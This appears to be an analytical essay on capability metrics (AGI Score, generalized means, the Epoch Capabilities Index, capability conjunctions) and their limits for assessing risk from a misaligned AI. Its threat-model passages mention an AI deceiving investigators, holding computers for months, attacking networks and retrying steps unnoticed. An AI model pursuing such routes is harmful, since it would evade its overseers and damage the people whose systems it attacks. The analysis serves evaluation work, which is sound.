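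The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* suggests level 5 on all nine of its scales as a possible benchmark for human-level general intelligence. The OECD considers this more practical than DeepMind's criterion, "outperforms 100% of humans", which it regards as abstract and hard to measure. A follow-up working paper, *The OECD AI exposure measure*, compares AI's ratings on the nine scales with the abilities that each occupation requires. Threat modelling requires a similar comparison with the abilities needed for a particular route to harm, but it would have to use the profile of an actual system and far more specific abilities.

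### Generality as consistency

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) defines a system as general if it succeeds at all tasks up to some level of difficulty, however low that level is. This definition does not involve counting domains.

They plot the system's success rate, ψ(h), against task difficulty, h. Capability is the area under the curve, and generality is the reciprocal of a quantity called spread:

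Ψ = ∫ψ(h) dh, S = √(2∫hψ(h) dh − Ψ²), generality = 1/S.

Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. One system solves every task up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder. Its capability is 5, its spread is √(25 − 25) = 0, and its generality is infinite. Another system solves half the tasks at every difficulty. Its capability is also 5, but its spread is √(50 − 25) = 5, so its generality is 0.2. The 15-puzzle model described earlier would also lose generality if difficulty meant the number of moves to the solution, because it failed on some of the easiest boards.

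In the experiments, high capability often did not come with high generality. On a test of completing letter series, two simple programs that looked for arithmetic patterns had high capability but were less general than most of the 48 people tested. They solved some hard series that fit those patterns but missed easy ones that didn't. Among 496 people solving mazes, the correlation between capability and generality was only 0.03.

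A single capability score would be enough if a system were perfectly general, meaning that it solved every task with a difficulty below its capability and none above. A more capable system of this kind could do everything a less capable one could. To judge whether a system could complete a route to harm, an analyst would need to know only its capability and the difficulty of the hardest step. As generality falls, the score becomes a less reliable guide to whether the system can manage any particular step.

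The condition is hard to check because the answer depends on how researchers measure difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that classify iris flowers and found that the correlation between capability and generality was −0.32 with one measure of difficulty and 0.11 with another. The program that ranked as most general also changed with the measure. They suggest that a universal measure of difficulty may be possible. Without one, an analyst has no principled way to say whether finding a software flaw is harder than deceiving a security team for a month, so they cannot plot both on the same curve.

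## What an average hides

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) averages a system's capability profile into one number, an AGI Score from 0% to 100%. The paper counts an AI as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and a system that scores 100% meets that definition.

### The AGI Score

The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed over about a century by analysing which test results rise and fall together. Hendrycks and colleagues use ten broad domains from the theory and make each worth 10 points. They scored GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

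| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | comprehension, composition, usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | solving unfamiliar problems, planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | learning lasting new information | 0 | 0 |
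| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | understanding and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The zero for memory storage means that neither model could retain what it learned during use. The test questions include "What was the main conflict in the movie I showed to you last weekend?" and a request to format a balance sheet according to a standard discussed earlier in the week.

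The totals depend partly on the grader's judgement because the score has no fixed set of questions. Graders work through task descriptions with whatever tests are available, so two graders may reach different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues first gave GPT-5 58% overall, with 5 points for working memory, and later corrected these to 57% and 4 points.

Hendrycks and colleagues have not published scores for newer models, and in August 2026 their website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. That September, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with many proposed tests of general intelligence, but noted that nobody had directly evaluated the model on some of the dimensions involved. The 57% score is for a model from the summer of 2025, and the best current models would probably score considerably higher.

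In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, one of the score's creators, estimates a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on the essay, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

### How much a total can hide

An average is a form of compensatory aggregation, in which strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. GPT-5's 10 points for mathematics and 0 for memory storage count the same as 5 points for each. Under non-compensatory aggregation, a serious weakness limits the result no matter how strong the other abilities are.

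Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score "could be misleading." Their example is a system that scores 90% overall but 0% on memory storage, which would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole cognitive profile along with the total. They also compare a mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest parts, although their formula adds the scores for each ability together.

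The problem disappears at 100%, because a system can average 100% only if it gets full marks in every domain. This fits Aguilera Briones's reading of the definition, which requires a system to match people across the full profile. The score is therefore a reasonable test of whether a system has reached this kind of AGI, but it is much less informative about systems that haven't.

If the average across the ten domains is A%, the weakest domain can be as low as (10A − 900)%, or zero if that is negative. At an average of 90%, one domain can be at zero, as in the amnesia example. At 95%, the level in Khoja's forecast, the weakest domain must score at least 50%. At 57%, up to four domains could be at zero.

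Those limits apply to whole domains, and a system with a very high total can still lack narrower abilities. Planning is worth 1 point out of 100, and so is adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated rule from feedback. Musical judgement and rhythm are also worth 1 point each. A system that was perfect at everything except planning and adaptation would score 98%, the same as one that lacked only musical judgement and rhythm. The difference between those two systems would matter a great deal in most threat models for a misaligned AI.

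The total can also make a system look weaker than it would be in practice. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models did worse than most people on a visual reasoning test, but better than most people when given the same puzzles as text, which raised their scores by 15 to 40 points. They conclude that the models' main difficulty was probably seeing the puzzles rather than reasoning about them. Poor vision also lowered GPT-5's scores for working memory and speed, so a single weakness affected several domains. Those lost points might not matter for a harm that a system could carry out entirely through text commands.

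### Averages that penalize weakness

One response is to keep a single number but combine the scores differently. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential domain. Fourati notes that limited working memory or processing speed can hold back a person's reasoning, and that the weakest component can limit a whole engineered system.

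Fourati uses the generalized mean:

M_p = [(1/n) Σ sᵢᵖ]^(1/p).

Here sᵢ is the score in domain i, n is the number of domains, and the exponent p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses, with lower values allowing less. Several familiar ways of combining scores are special cases, and a system with scores of 90 and 10 shows how they differ.

- With p = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean, which is the ordinary average: (90 + 10)/2 = 50.
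- As p approaches 0, it gives the geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores and takes the nth root: √(90 × 10) = 30.
- With p = −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which divides n by the sum of the reciprocals: 2/(1/90 + 1/10) = 18.
- As p goes to minus infinity, it gives the minimum, 10.

A system with scores of 50 and 50 gets 50 under every type of mean, so the gap between the arithmetic mean and the others reflects how uneven the scores are.

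Fourati considers the minimum too strict to be useful because it changes only when the weakest domain improves. Fourati instead proposes averaging M_p over all p from −1 to 1, which is the area under the curve of M_p divided by the width of that range. Fourati applied this average to the AGI Score's domains, using the uncorrected 58% for GPT-5.

| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
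| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| p = −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Area measure | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5 looked more than halfway to human level on the arithmetic mean but less than a quarter of the way on the area measure. Fourati also simulated a model that scored 30% on memory storage and matched GPT-5 on everything else. That change would raise the arithmetic mean only from 58% to 61%, but it would raise the geometric mean from 16% to 55%.

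Fourati considers even 24% optimistic, because the domain scores are themselves averages. GPT-5 scored 70% on on-the-spot reasoning despite scoring zero on adaptation, one of the narrower abilities in that domain. A geometric mean within the domain lowers the 70% to 19% if the narrower abilities keep their original weights, and to 5% if they are weighted equally.

### The value in place of zero

The geometric mean multiplies scores together, so a single zero makes the whole mean zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth. The result for GPT-5 depends heavily on this substitution.

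With a perfect score written as 1, GPT-5's nine other scores multiply to

0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.009072.

The geometric mean is the tenth root of this number times the value used for memory storage. With one millionth, it is

(0.009072 × 0.000001)^(1/10) ≈ 0.157, or about 16%.

With 1% instead, it is

(0.009072 × 0.01)^(1/10) ≈ 0.394, or about 39%.

| Value in place of zero | GPT-4, geometric mean | GPT-5, geometric mean |
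|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% (one millionth) | 0.2% | 15.7% |
| 0.1% | 3.7% | 31.3% |
| 1% | 9.3% | 39.4% |

Each tenfold increase in the value that replaces zeros raises GPT-5's geometric mean by about 26%. GPT-4's rises faster because it has four zeros. GPT-5's geometric mean is about 68 times GPT-4's when the replacement value is one millionth, but about 4 times when it is 1%. The result also depends on the units. Fourati's formula is written for scores from 0 to 100, and on that scale a replacement value of one millionth would give GPT-5 about 10%. The published 16% matches a scale from 0 to 1.

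The area measure is less sensitive, but replacing one millionth with 1% still raises it from 24% to about 36%. This weakens one of Fourati's arguments for the measure, which is that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a hard test of abstract reasoning where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. The match would be much worse at 36%. Even a close match would be weak evidence, since a benchmark score depends on how hard the questions are.

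The data give no reason to set memory storage at one millionth rather than 1%. Hendrycks and colleagues awarded whole points, so their scale has nothing between 0% and 10% of a domain, and they describe current models as scoring "near 0%" on memory storage. A model that remembered one thing in a hundred could easily have received a zero. Yet more than half of the improvement from 16% to 55% in Fourati's simulation would come from raising memory storage from one millionth to 1%, and the AGI Score is too coarse to show that difference.

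An evaluator could reduce this problem by measuring weak abilities more finely, or by reporting results for several replacement values. Neither would address a more basic limitation of using these measures to judge risk.

### Which weakness?

Like the jaggedness index, all the means in Fourati's family don't depend on which score belongs to which ability. If GPT-5 had perfect memory and no mathematical ability, with its other scores unchanged, it would still get 58% on the average, 16% on the geometric mean and 24% on the area measure.

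The system with perfect scores in nine domains and zero for memory storage has an average of 90%, and a geometric mean of 25% if one millionth replaces the zero. One route to harm might require the system to keep control of computers for months while learning from what defenders do. If the system really can't retain anything it learns, this route may fail, in which case the 90% overstates the danger. Another route might only require it to break into a network and steal a file in one afternoon. Memory storage may be irrelevant to that attack, so the 25% may understate the danger.

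A stricter exponent would make the second error worse. The harmonic mean and the minimum would both be close to zero, even though the system could steal the file as well as before. For an evaluator trying not to miss a dangerous system, this could be a more serious error than the one the average produces.

The same thing can happen with real scores. Fourati also applied the method to published results on 17 benchmarks for four models from 2025. GPT-5.1's arithmetic mean is 58.2, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4.5's 56.5, but their geometric means, 39.7 and 42.3, reverse that order. Much of the change comes from one test of understanding computer screens, where GPT-5.1 scored 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36.2. Without that test, GPT-5.1 has the higher geometric mean, 46.2 to 42.7.

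Screen understanding matters for a system that clicks through ordinary websites, but much less for one that works by typing commands. On the benchmark for coding in a text terminal, GPT-5.1 led 47.6 to 42.8. An analyst worried about attacks through a terminal would have been wrong to consider GPT-5.1 the less capable model because of its geometric mean. The average gives the right order for that test, but only by luck, because it also includes scores for chart reading and multilingual questions.

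Fourati's measure adds information about balance that the average lacks. Fourati does not propose it as a risk score, and acknowledges that no single number can fully capture general intelligence and that any total depends on the tests behind it. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise separate generality from danger, noting that AI able to create pandemic pathogens or wage cyberwarfare could arrive before or after AGI. An analyst using either kind of mean to assess a threat would first have to decide which abilities to include, and that choice would largely determine the result.

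### When a strength covers a weakness

Even a zero score on a relevant ability needs interpretation, because developers often find ways around a model's weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds in which a strength in one area compensates for a profound weakness in another and hides it. These workarounds change what the system can do, whereas a compensatory average offsets the weakness only in the score.

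For example, a language model can use working memory in place of long-term memory. The model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. If the window is large enough, a developer can fill it with a whole project's code and a record of earlier work, and the model can answer questions as if it remembered the project. The model itself has not changed. It rereads the record each time, and without the record it would have no information about the project in a new session.

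This works well for short tasks but becomes slow and expensive as the record grows, and too much material can overload the model's attention. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that it fails for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. *Continual Learning*, an essay on AI memory, describes how a model loses whatever part of a large codebase doesn't fit in its context window. Someone who tested the model only on an afternoon's work might not notice this weakness.

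The second example is document retrieval. Khoja and Hiscott report that GPT-5 made up answers to more than 30% of the questions on a factual test taken without internet access. Developers can reduce such errors with a program that searches a collection of documents and gives the model the relevant passages before it answers. The answers improve, but the model's own recall remains as unreliable as before. Hendrycks and colleagues add that retrieval hides the lack of a memory that updates with experience. The model can use a fact found by a search without having learned from its earlier attempts.

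Workarounds of this kind are now routine. Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that current language models can use other software to make up for their weaknesses. The software around a model can also change its score greatly. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments, under the standard setup. The same model scored 99.9% with an adapter that kept its reasoning from one request to the next, which the standard setup did not do.

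Hendrycks and colleagues treat contortions mainly as a source of false confidence, because they can make a system look more general than it is. To avoid being misled, they test each ability separately, which is why GPT-5 could handle long documents and still get zero for memory storage. For someone assessing risk, the danger is underestimating a model, because one that scores zero on its own might still succeed with a large context window and searchable notes. A test with those tools should last as long as it would take to cause the harm, since an afternoon's test would not reveal a workaround that fails after a week.

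## The statistical case for a single index

A statistical index takes its weights from the data, whereas an average like the AGI Score depends on weights that someone chose. If models that do well on one test nearly always do well on the others, a single number loses little of the capability profile. It might also be a reasonable guide to abilities that nobody has tested, which would make it very useful for judging risk.

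### The general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call this pattern, in which every test correlates positively with every other, the positive manifold. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores, plotted against each other, lie exactly on a rising line, −1 means a falling line, and 0 means no linear relation.) Spearman attributed the pattern to a single underlying ability, general intelligence, or g.

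AI benchmarks follow the same pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that all 28 correlations among eight benchmarks were positive, with an average of 0.82. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how models rank on different benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for two from different categories. A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics test almost as well as its rank on another mathematics test would.

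Principal component analysis measures how much of this agreement one number can capture. It finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most between models, which is the first principal component. It then finds a second sum, unrelated to the first, that captures as much as possible of the remaining variance (the square of the standard deviation), and so on. If K tests all have the same positive correlation r with one another, the first component's share of the variance is

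[1 + (K − 1)r]/K.

For ten tests with a correlation of 0.73, the share is 76%. For ten unrelated tests it is only 10%.

A general factor is a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation in a set of test scores. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a general factor that accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half the variance and gives every benchmark a positive weight. In people, a general factor usually accounts for 40% to 60%. These shares aren't directly comparable, because each depends on which tests the researchers included and how many.

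### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models and benchmarks on one scale. It uses the same S-shaped curve that test designers use for single tasks, but applies it to whole benchmarks:

score = σ(α(C − D)).

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. Only the scores are known at the start, so a computer searches for the combination of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fits them.

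This makes it possible to compare models that have never been tested on the same benchmark. Suppose model A scores 73% on an easy benchmark and model B scores 27% on a hard one. A third model was tested on both, scoring 88% on the easy benchmark and 50% on the hard one. If both slopes are 1, the third model's capability is 2 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and equal to the hard benchmark's difficulty, so the hard benchmark is 2 units harder. A is 1 unit above the easy benchmark and B is 1 unit below the hard one, so A and B are equally capable.

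Most of the possible scores are missing, so the index relies heavily on such links. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, used 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks for the current version of the index, which covers 264 models with at least four scores each.

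The index's units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. If a model improved from 140 to 150, its expected score would rise from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

The best evidence for the index is that it can predict a different kind of result, a model's time horizon. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this as the time people take to do tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models, then tested it on the rest. The line explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks, although a few benchmarks did better than the index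 on far fewer models. Time horizons have since become one of the ECI's inputs, so agreement between them and the index is no longer an independent check.

An index is also good for measuring the pace of progress, because individual benchmarks soon become too easy. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in September 2024. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year.

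The size of the gap between two models is less certain than their order, however. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that these equal steps depend on the curve chosen to fit the scores. A different curve might fit just as well and give different gaps, while leaving the models in roughly the same order. Even if the steps were equal in capability, they might not be equal in danger, since one ten-point rise could add the last ability an attack needs and another could add nothing relevant to it.

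### One ability or many?

Ho and colleagues say that a single number cannot fully describe a model's capabilities. Some of the index's errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its index score predicted. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better.

In Epoch AI's analysis, models score high on the second principal component if they are good at using computers and carrying out long tasks but relatively weak at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". Its size was only borderline significant when compared with components from random data, and the remaining components were no larger than noise.

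The remaining variation may include real differences in ability as well as noise. If only one benchmark measures an ability, and that ability is unrelated to the others, its variation will not form a large shared component. The analysis then cannot separate this variation from random error, even if a threat model depends on that ability.

The large first component has two possible explanations, which Epoch AI calls the "deep" world and the "contingent" world. In the deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In the contingent world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work to improve, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all.

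Suppose that every new model scores 10 points higher than the last in both coding and biology. A single improvement could have raised both scores, or one team could have worked on coding and another on biology. The scores would be the same either way, so no analysis of them could show which explanation is right.

Suppose a threat also requires deceiving investigators, and no team has worked on that. In the deep world, this ability would rise along with the other two, and the index would be a reasonable guide to it. In the contingent world, it might lag far behind, in which case the index would overstate it. The index could also understate an ability, because a developer could train a model intensively in hacking without raising most of its other scores. Developers in the contingent world might be able to keep a dangerous ability low by not training it, while in the deep world they would have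 to hold back the model's other abilities too.

Claudiness is some evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and long tasks and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics without further work. The evidence is weak, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and the truth could easily lie in between, with training in one area helping in closely related areas but not in distant ones. The common cause may be model size rather than an ability, since the dominant factor Kearns found appeared to be a proxy for size.

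A better test would measure an unusual ability that developers have not trained for and check whether it follows the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues came fairly close to this. They adapted three tests that neuropsychologists use on patients and gave them to ten models. The combined score had a correlation of 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, as we would expect in the deep world. But the picture version of one test, a set of abstract pattern puzzles, had a correlation of only 0.09 with that average. With so few models, the 0.09 figure is very uncertain. Even if all ten took the puzzles, it would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

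### How pooling over time inflates correlation

Later models are better than earlier ones at almost everything, so putting them in the same analysis raises the correlations. Take four models and two tests:

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Early A | 20 | 30 |
| Early B | 30 | 20 |
| Later A | 80 | 90 |
| Later B | 90 | 80 |

Within each period, the correlation is −1 because the model that is better on one test is worse on the other. Across all four models, the correlation is about 0.95, and the first principal component explains 97% of the variance. An analyst who saw only the pooled result might conclude that the two tests measure nearly the same ability.

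Using ranks helps less than one might expect. The rank correlation for these four models is 0.6, and it would rise to 0.94 with five such periods instead of two. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own figures. Its time-horizon data run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark.

The pooled correlation is the right one for predicting that the models of 2028 will probably do better than those of 2024 on both tests. But an analyst needs the correlation among models from the same period to choose the safer of two models released in the same month, or to estimate how good a new model is at one ability from its score on another.

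Krakauer tried to separate the two by grouping models by release date and analysing four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the next six months, and 64% among four later models. When Krakauer instead added the models one by one to a single pool, the share stayed above 90%, so pooling hid the decline.

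Krakauer attributes the fall to specialisation, as developers moved from making models larger to adding reasoning and tools. But the last figure is weak evidence because it covers so few models. If four models took four unrelated tests with normally distributed scores, the first component would still account for about 60% of the variance on average. Krakauer also notes that the data are too thin to confirm a second factor. The earlier decline has more support, since the share also fell from 92% to 77% when Krakauer used five benchmarks, but each of those periods had only seven models.

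Krakauer also removed the first component and looked at the remaining correlations among the five benchmarks. Most were negative, and they averaged −0.24. With five benchmarks, removing a component like this one is enough to produce an average of about −0.25. The component has nearly equal weights, so it is close to a plain average, and once it is removed, each model's remaining scores must sum to roughly zero. A positive remaining score on one benchmark must therefore be offset by negative scores on others. The negative average does not reflect trade-offs between abilities, as Krakauer interprets it, though some individual pairs might.

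To remove the effect of progress over time, Krakauer estimated how much each benchmark's scores rose with release date and subtracted that trend. Across 19 models, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive. So progress over time explains only part of the general factor, at least on these five benchmarks, most of which test knowledge, mathematics or code.

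### Four axes instead of one

Under the ECI's formula, a higher capability raises the predicted score on every benchmark. The formula therefore cannot predict that one test-taker will score higher than another on some benchmarks and lower on others, and every such reversal counts as an error. This may be tolerable when comparing AI models with each other, but the formula fails badly when people are included. Most people get nearly everything right on ARC-AGI's pattern puzzles and do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions. Many models do the opposite, so no single ordering can fit both results.

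In September 2026, researchers published an extension of the ECI that gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one. Each benchmark has its own weights for the four abilities, and the weighted sum replaces the single capability in the formula. The researchers estimated these abilities for the models and for nine groups of people, ranging from average adults to committees of experts. They named each ability after the benchmarks that depend on it most.

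| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models, August 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | abstract visual puzzles | probably above average people, below experts | reach domain experts by spring 2027 and top performers by mid-2028 |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | graduate-level science, hard mathematics, hazardous biology and chemistry | above every human group | already passed |
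| Agentic capabilities | software projects, remote freelance work | about level with a skilled generalist | pass committees of experts by mid-2027 |
| Legacy question answering | older general-knowledge tests | not tested | none |

The four-axis model predicted held-out scores much better than a one-axis version did. It also gives an analyst more information, since a system can be far above people in scientific knowledge but only level with them at long tasks. However, a science score "above every human group" mostly reflects breadth of recall. Specialists with PhDs averaged only 43% on the chemistry test, and answering such questions well is very different from completing a laboratory procedure.

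These results rest on sparse data, with only 6% of the possible scores available and about six scores for the average test-taker. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis settled on different sets of axes, so the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists on every axis and that each new model in a family probably improves on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. In those runs, the best models were still below average people in fluid intelligence and would soon pass every human group on agentic tasks.

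The forecasts also assume that recent trends will continue, and new models can quickly make them outdated. GPT-6 Astra achieved a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapter, which suggests that the forecast dates for fluid intelligence may be too late.

Like an ordinary average, the weighted sum is compensatory, meaning that strength in one ability can offset weakness in another. The researchers also tried a non-compensatory version, which multiplies together a separate curve for each ability. Suppose a task needs two abilities, and a system has a 90% chance of managing the part that needs the first and a 10% chance of managing the part that needs the second. Multiplying gives a 9% chance of success. The compensatory version gives 50%, because the strength and the weakness cancel out.

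The non-compensatory version did not converge, meaning that its estimates never stabilized. A compromise between the two converged only under heavy constraints and made worse predictions. There may be too few scores to support the more demanding model, so these results are not evidence that abilities make up for one another. But the best available version still can't represent a task that fails whenever one ability is missing.

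### Abilities that nobody has tested

Even when scores on two tests are highly correlated, knowing one leaves a lot of uncertainty about the other. Suppose the scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.73, and a model is one standard deviation above average on the first test. The best guess is that it is 0.73 standard deviations above average on the second, but the uncertainty around that guess is √(1 − 0.73²) = 0.68 standard deviations. There is about a 14% chance that the model is below average on the second test. If two models are picked at random, the one that does better on the first test will do worse on the second about 24% of the time.

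Those calculations require scores from many models on both tests. If nobody has tested an ability, its correlation with the index is unknown. Assuming that this correlation resembles those between existing benchmarks would be risky, because the benchmarks are not a random sample of abilities. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable and widely used, and developers have the most reason to work on these. An ability that nobody sells or advertises could have a quite different correlation with the index.

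Correlation also doesn't measure how high the scores are. Suppose three models have index scores of 130, 140 and 150. Their scores on a test of deception might be 10, 20 and 30, or 70, 80 and 90. The correlation is 1 in both cases. If a route to harm requires a deception score of 60, none of the models meets the requirement in the first case and all of them do in the second. Someone has to test at least one model on deception to find out which case is real.

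The index becomes more useful once specific abilities have been tested. If a model failed a well-designed test of some ability, a new model with similar training and a lower index will probably fail too. This is close to how the Frontier Model Forum suggests using general benchmarks to compare a new model with an older one. A sudden rise in the index is a good reason to repeat the specific tests early. A lower index is much weaker evidence that a specialised model will fail, because, as Epoch AI warns, such a model may get a low ECI score despite being very capable in its own domain.

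Cybersecurity shows how much a capability index depends on its tests. The ECI's main pool contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* adds 34 to calculate a separate cyber index. An earlier version of that index, in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), used about fifteen and put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

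Most of those benchmarks measured how well a model could exploit a known flaw in software. The evidence that Mythos was also much better at finding new flaws was less clear. Companies using it reported far more new flaws, but they had also spent far more on looking, and in curl, a heavily checked code library, it found just one minor flaw. An attacker starting from scratch needs to both find and exploit a flaw, so even a cyber index could rise sharply without showing whether a model had improved at everything the attack required.

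## Stating a threat as a set of abilities needed together

A weighted sum can't represent a harm that fails whenever one ability is missing, but a list of minimum scores can.

### AND within a route, OR between routes

*Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* (2025), a blog post by the AI security company Irregular, states that a threat can usually come about through several combinations of capabilities, each with its own minimum requirements. A system poses the risk if it meets all the requirements for any one combination.

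In symbols, a threat is within a system's reach if there is at least one route r for which

sᵢ ≥ tᵣᵢ for every ability i on that route.

Here sᵢ is the system's score on ability i, and tᵣᵢ is the lowest score on that ability with which route r can succeed. AND joins the abilities that a route requires, which together form a capability conjunction, and OR joins the routes. A group of abilities that completes one route is a sufficient set, and a threat may have several such sets.

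Irregular gives the example of AI agents that attack large corporate networks without human direction. A model that can only spear-phish (send deceptive messages to chosen people) is irrelevant to this threat. The risk changes dramatically if the model also has basic skill in exploiting flaws and moving between machines inside a network. An additive index adds the same amount for phishing in both cases, although phishing contributes to this threat only in the second.

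An ability can be necessary for one route to a threat without being necessary for the threat itself. In the computer-takeover case, persuasion may be necessary for renting machines through someone else but not for breaking into them. If both routes require planning, then planning is necessary for the threat, though not sufficient. An ability is necessary for a threat only if every route requires it, and the level needed is the lowest that any route requires.

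An evaluator can show that a system has the abilities for a harm by finding one route for which it has every ability required, but showing that the system lacks those abilities means finding one missing on every route. A single missing ability is enough if all the routes require it, so very poor planning might rule out a whole threat. Otherwise the argument needs several missing abilities, and it fails if there is a route that nobody thought of.

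The evaluator also has to turn test results into levels. Irregular proposes running a model several times on tests of increasing difficulty, plotting its success rate, and recording the difficulty at which that rate falls to a chosen threshold, such as 10%. Irregular acknowledges that this discards information, and the choice of threshold matters a lot when a threat requires several abilities together. If a route has three steps, the system has an independent 10% chance at each, and one failure ends the attempt, its chance of completing the route is 1 in 1,000. If the system can retry a step without anyone noticing, 22 tries give it a 90% chance of passing that step. A 10% threshold therefore suits a step such as searching a private copy of a program for flaws, but it is much too low for a step where the first failure raises an alarm.

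### Why no cut-off on the mean works

Three invented systems show what goes wrong when an evaluator uses an average instead.

| System | Knowledge | Maths | Planning | Persuasion | Cyber skill | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| B | 100 | 100 | 30 | 40 | 80 | 70 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 55 |

Suppose a threat has one route, which requires a score of at least 60 in each of planning, persuasion and cyber skill. A and C qualify, but B doesn't because its planning and persuasion scores are too low.

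A cut-off on the mean must be 55 or lower to flag C, but that also flags B. A cut-off above 70 clears B, but also clears A and C. With a cut-off of 60, an evaluator would restrict B, which can't carry out the attack, and release C, which can.

Geometric and harmonic means penalize low scores, but they still rank B above C. The geometric means are 62.6 for B and 53.5 for C, and the harmonic means are 55.0 and 52.0. The minimum ranks the three systems correctly, with 70 for A, 40 for C and 30 for B, but only by luck. If C's maths score were 20, its minimum would fall below B's, even though C could carry out the attack just as well as before.

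Another idea is to average only the three relevant abilities, which gives 70 for A, 50 for B and 65 for C. A cut-off of 60 works for these systems, but it would also flag one that scored 95 in planning, 95 in persuasion and 10 in cyber skill, which is too low to hack. That system's average would be 67, higher than C's.

Different weights can't fix this either. Suppose a route requires at least 60 in both planning and cyber skill. One system scores 60 on each and qualifies. Two others fail: one scores 100 in planning and 30 in cyber skill, and the other scores the reverse. If the weights add up to 1, the qualifying system's weighted score is 60. The failing systems' weighted scores always add up to 130, so at least one of them gets 65 or more and ranks above the qualifying system.

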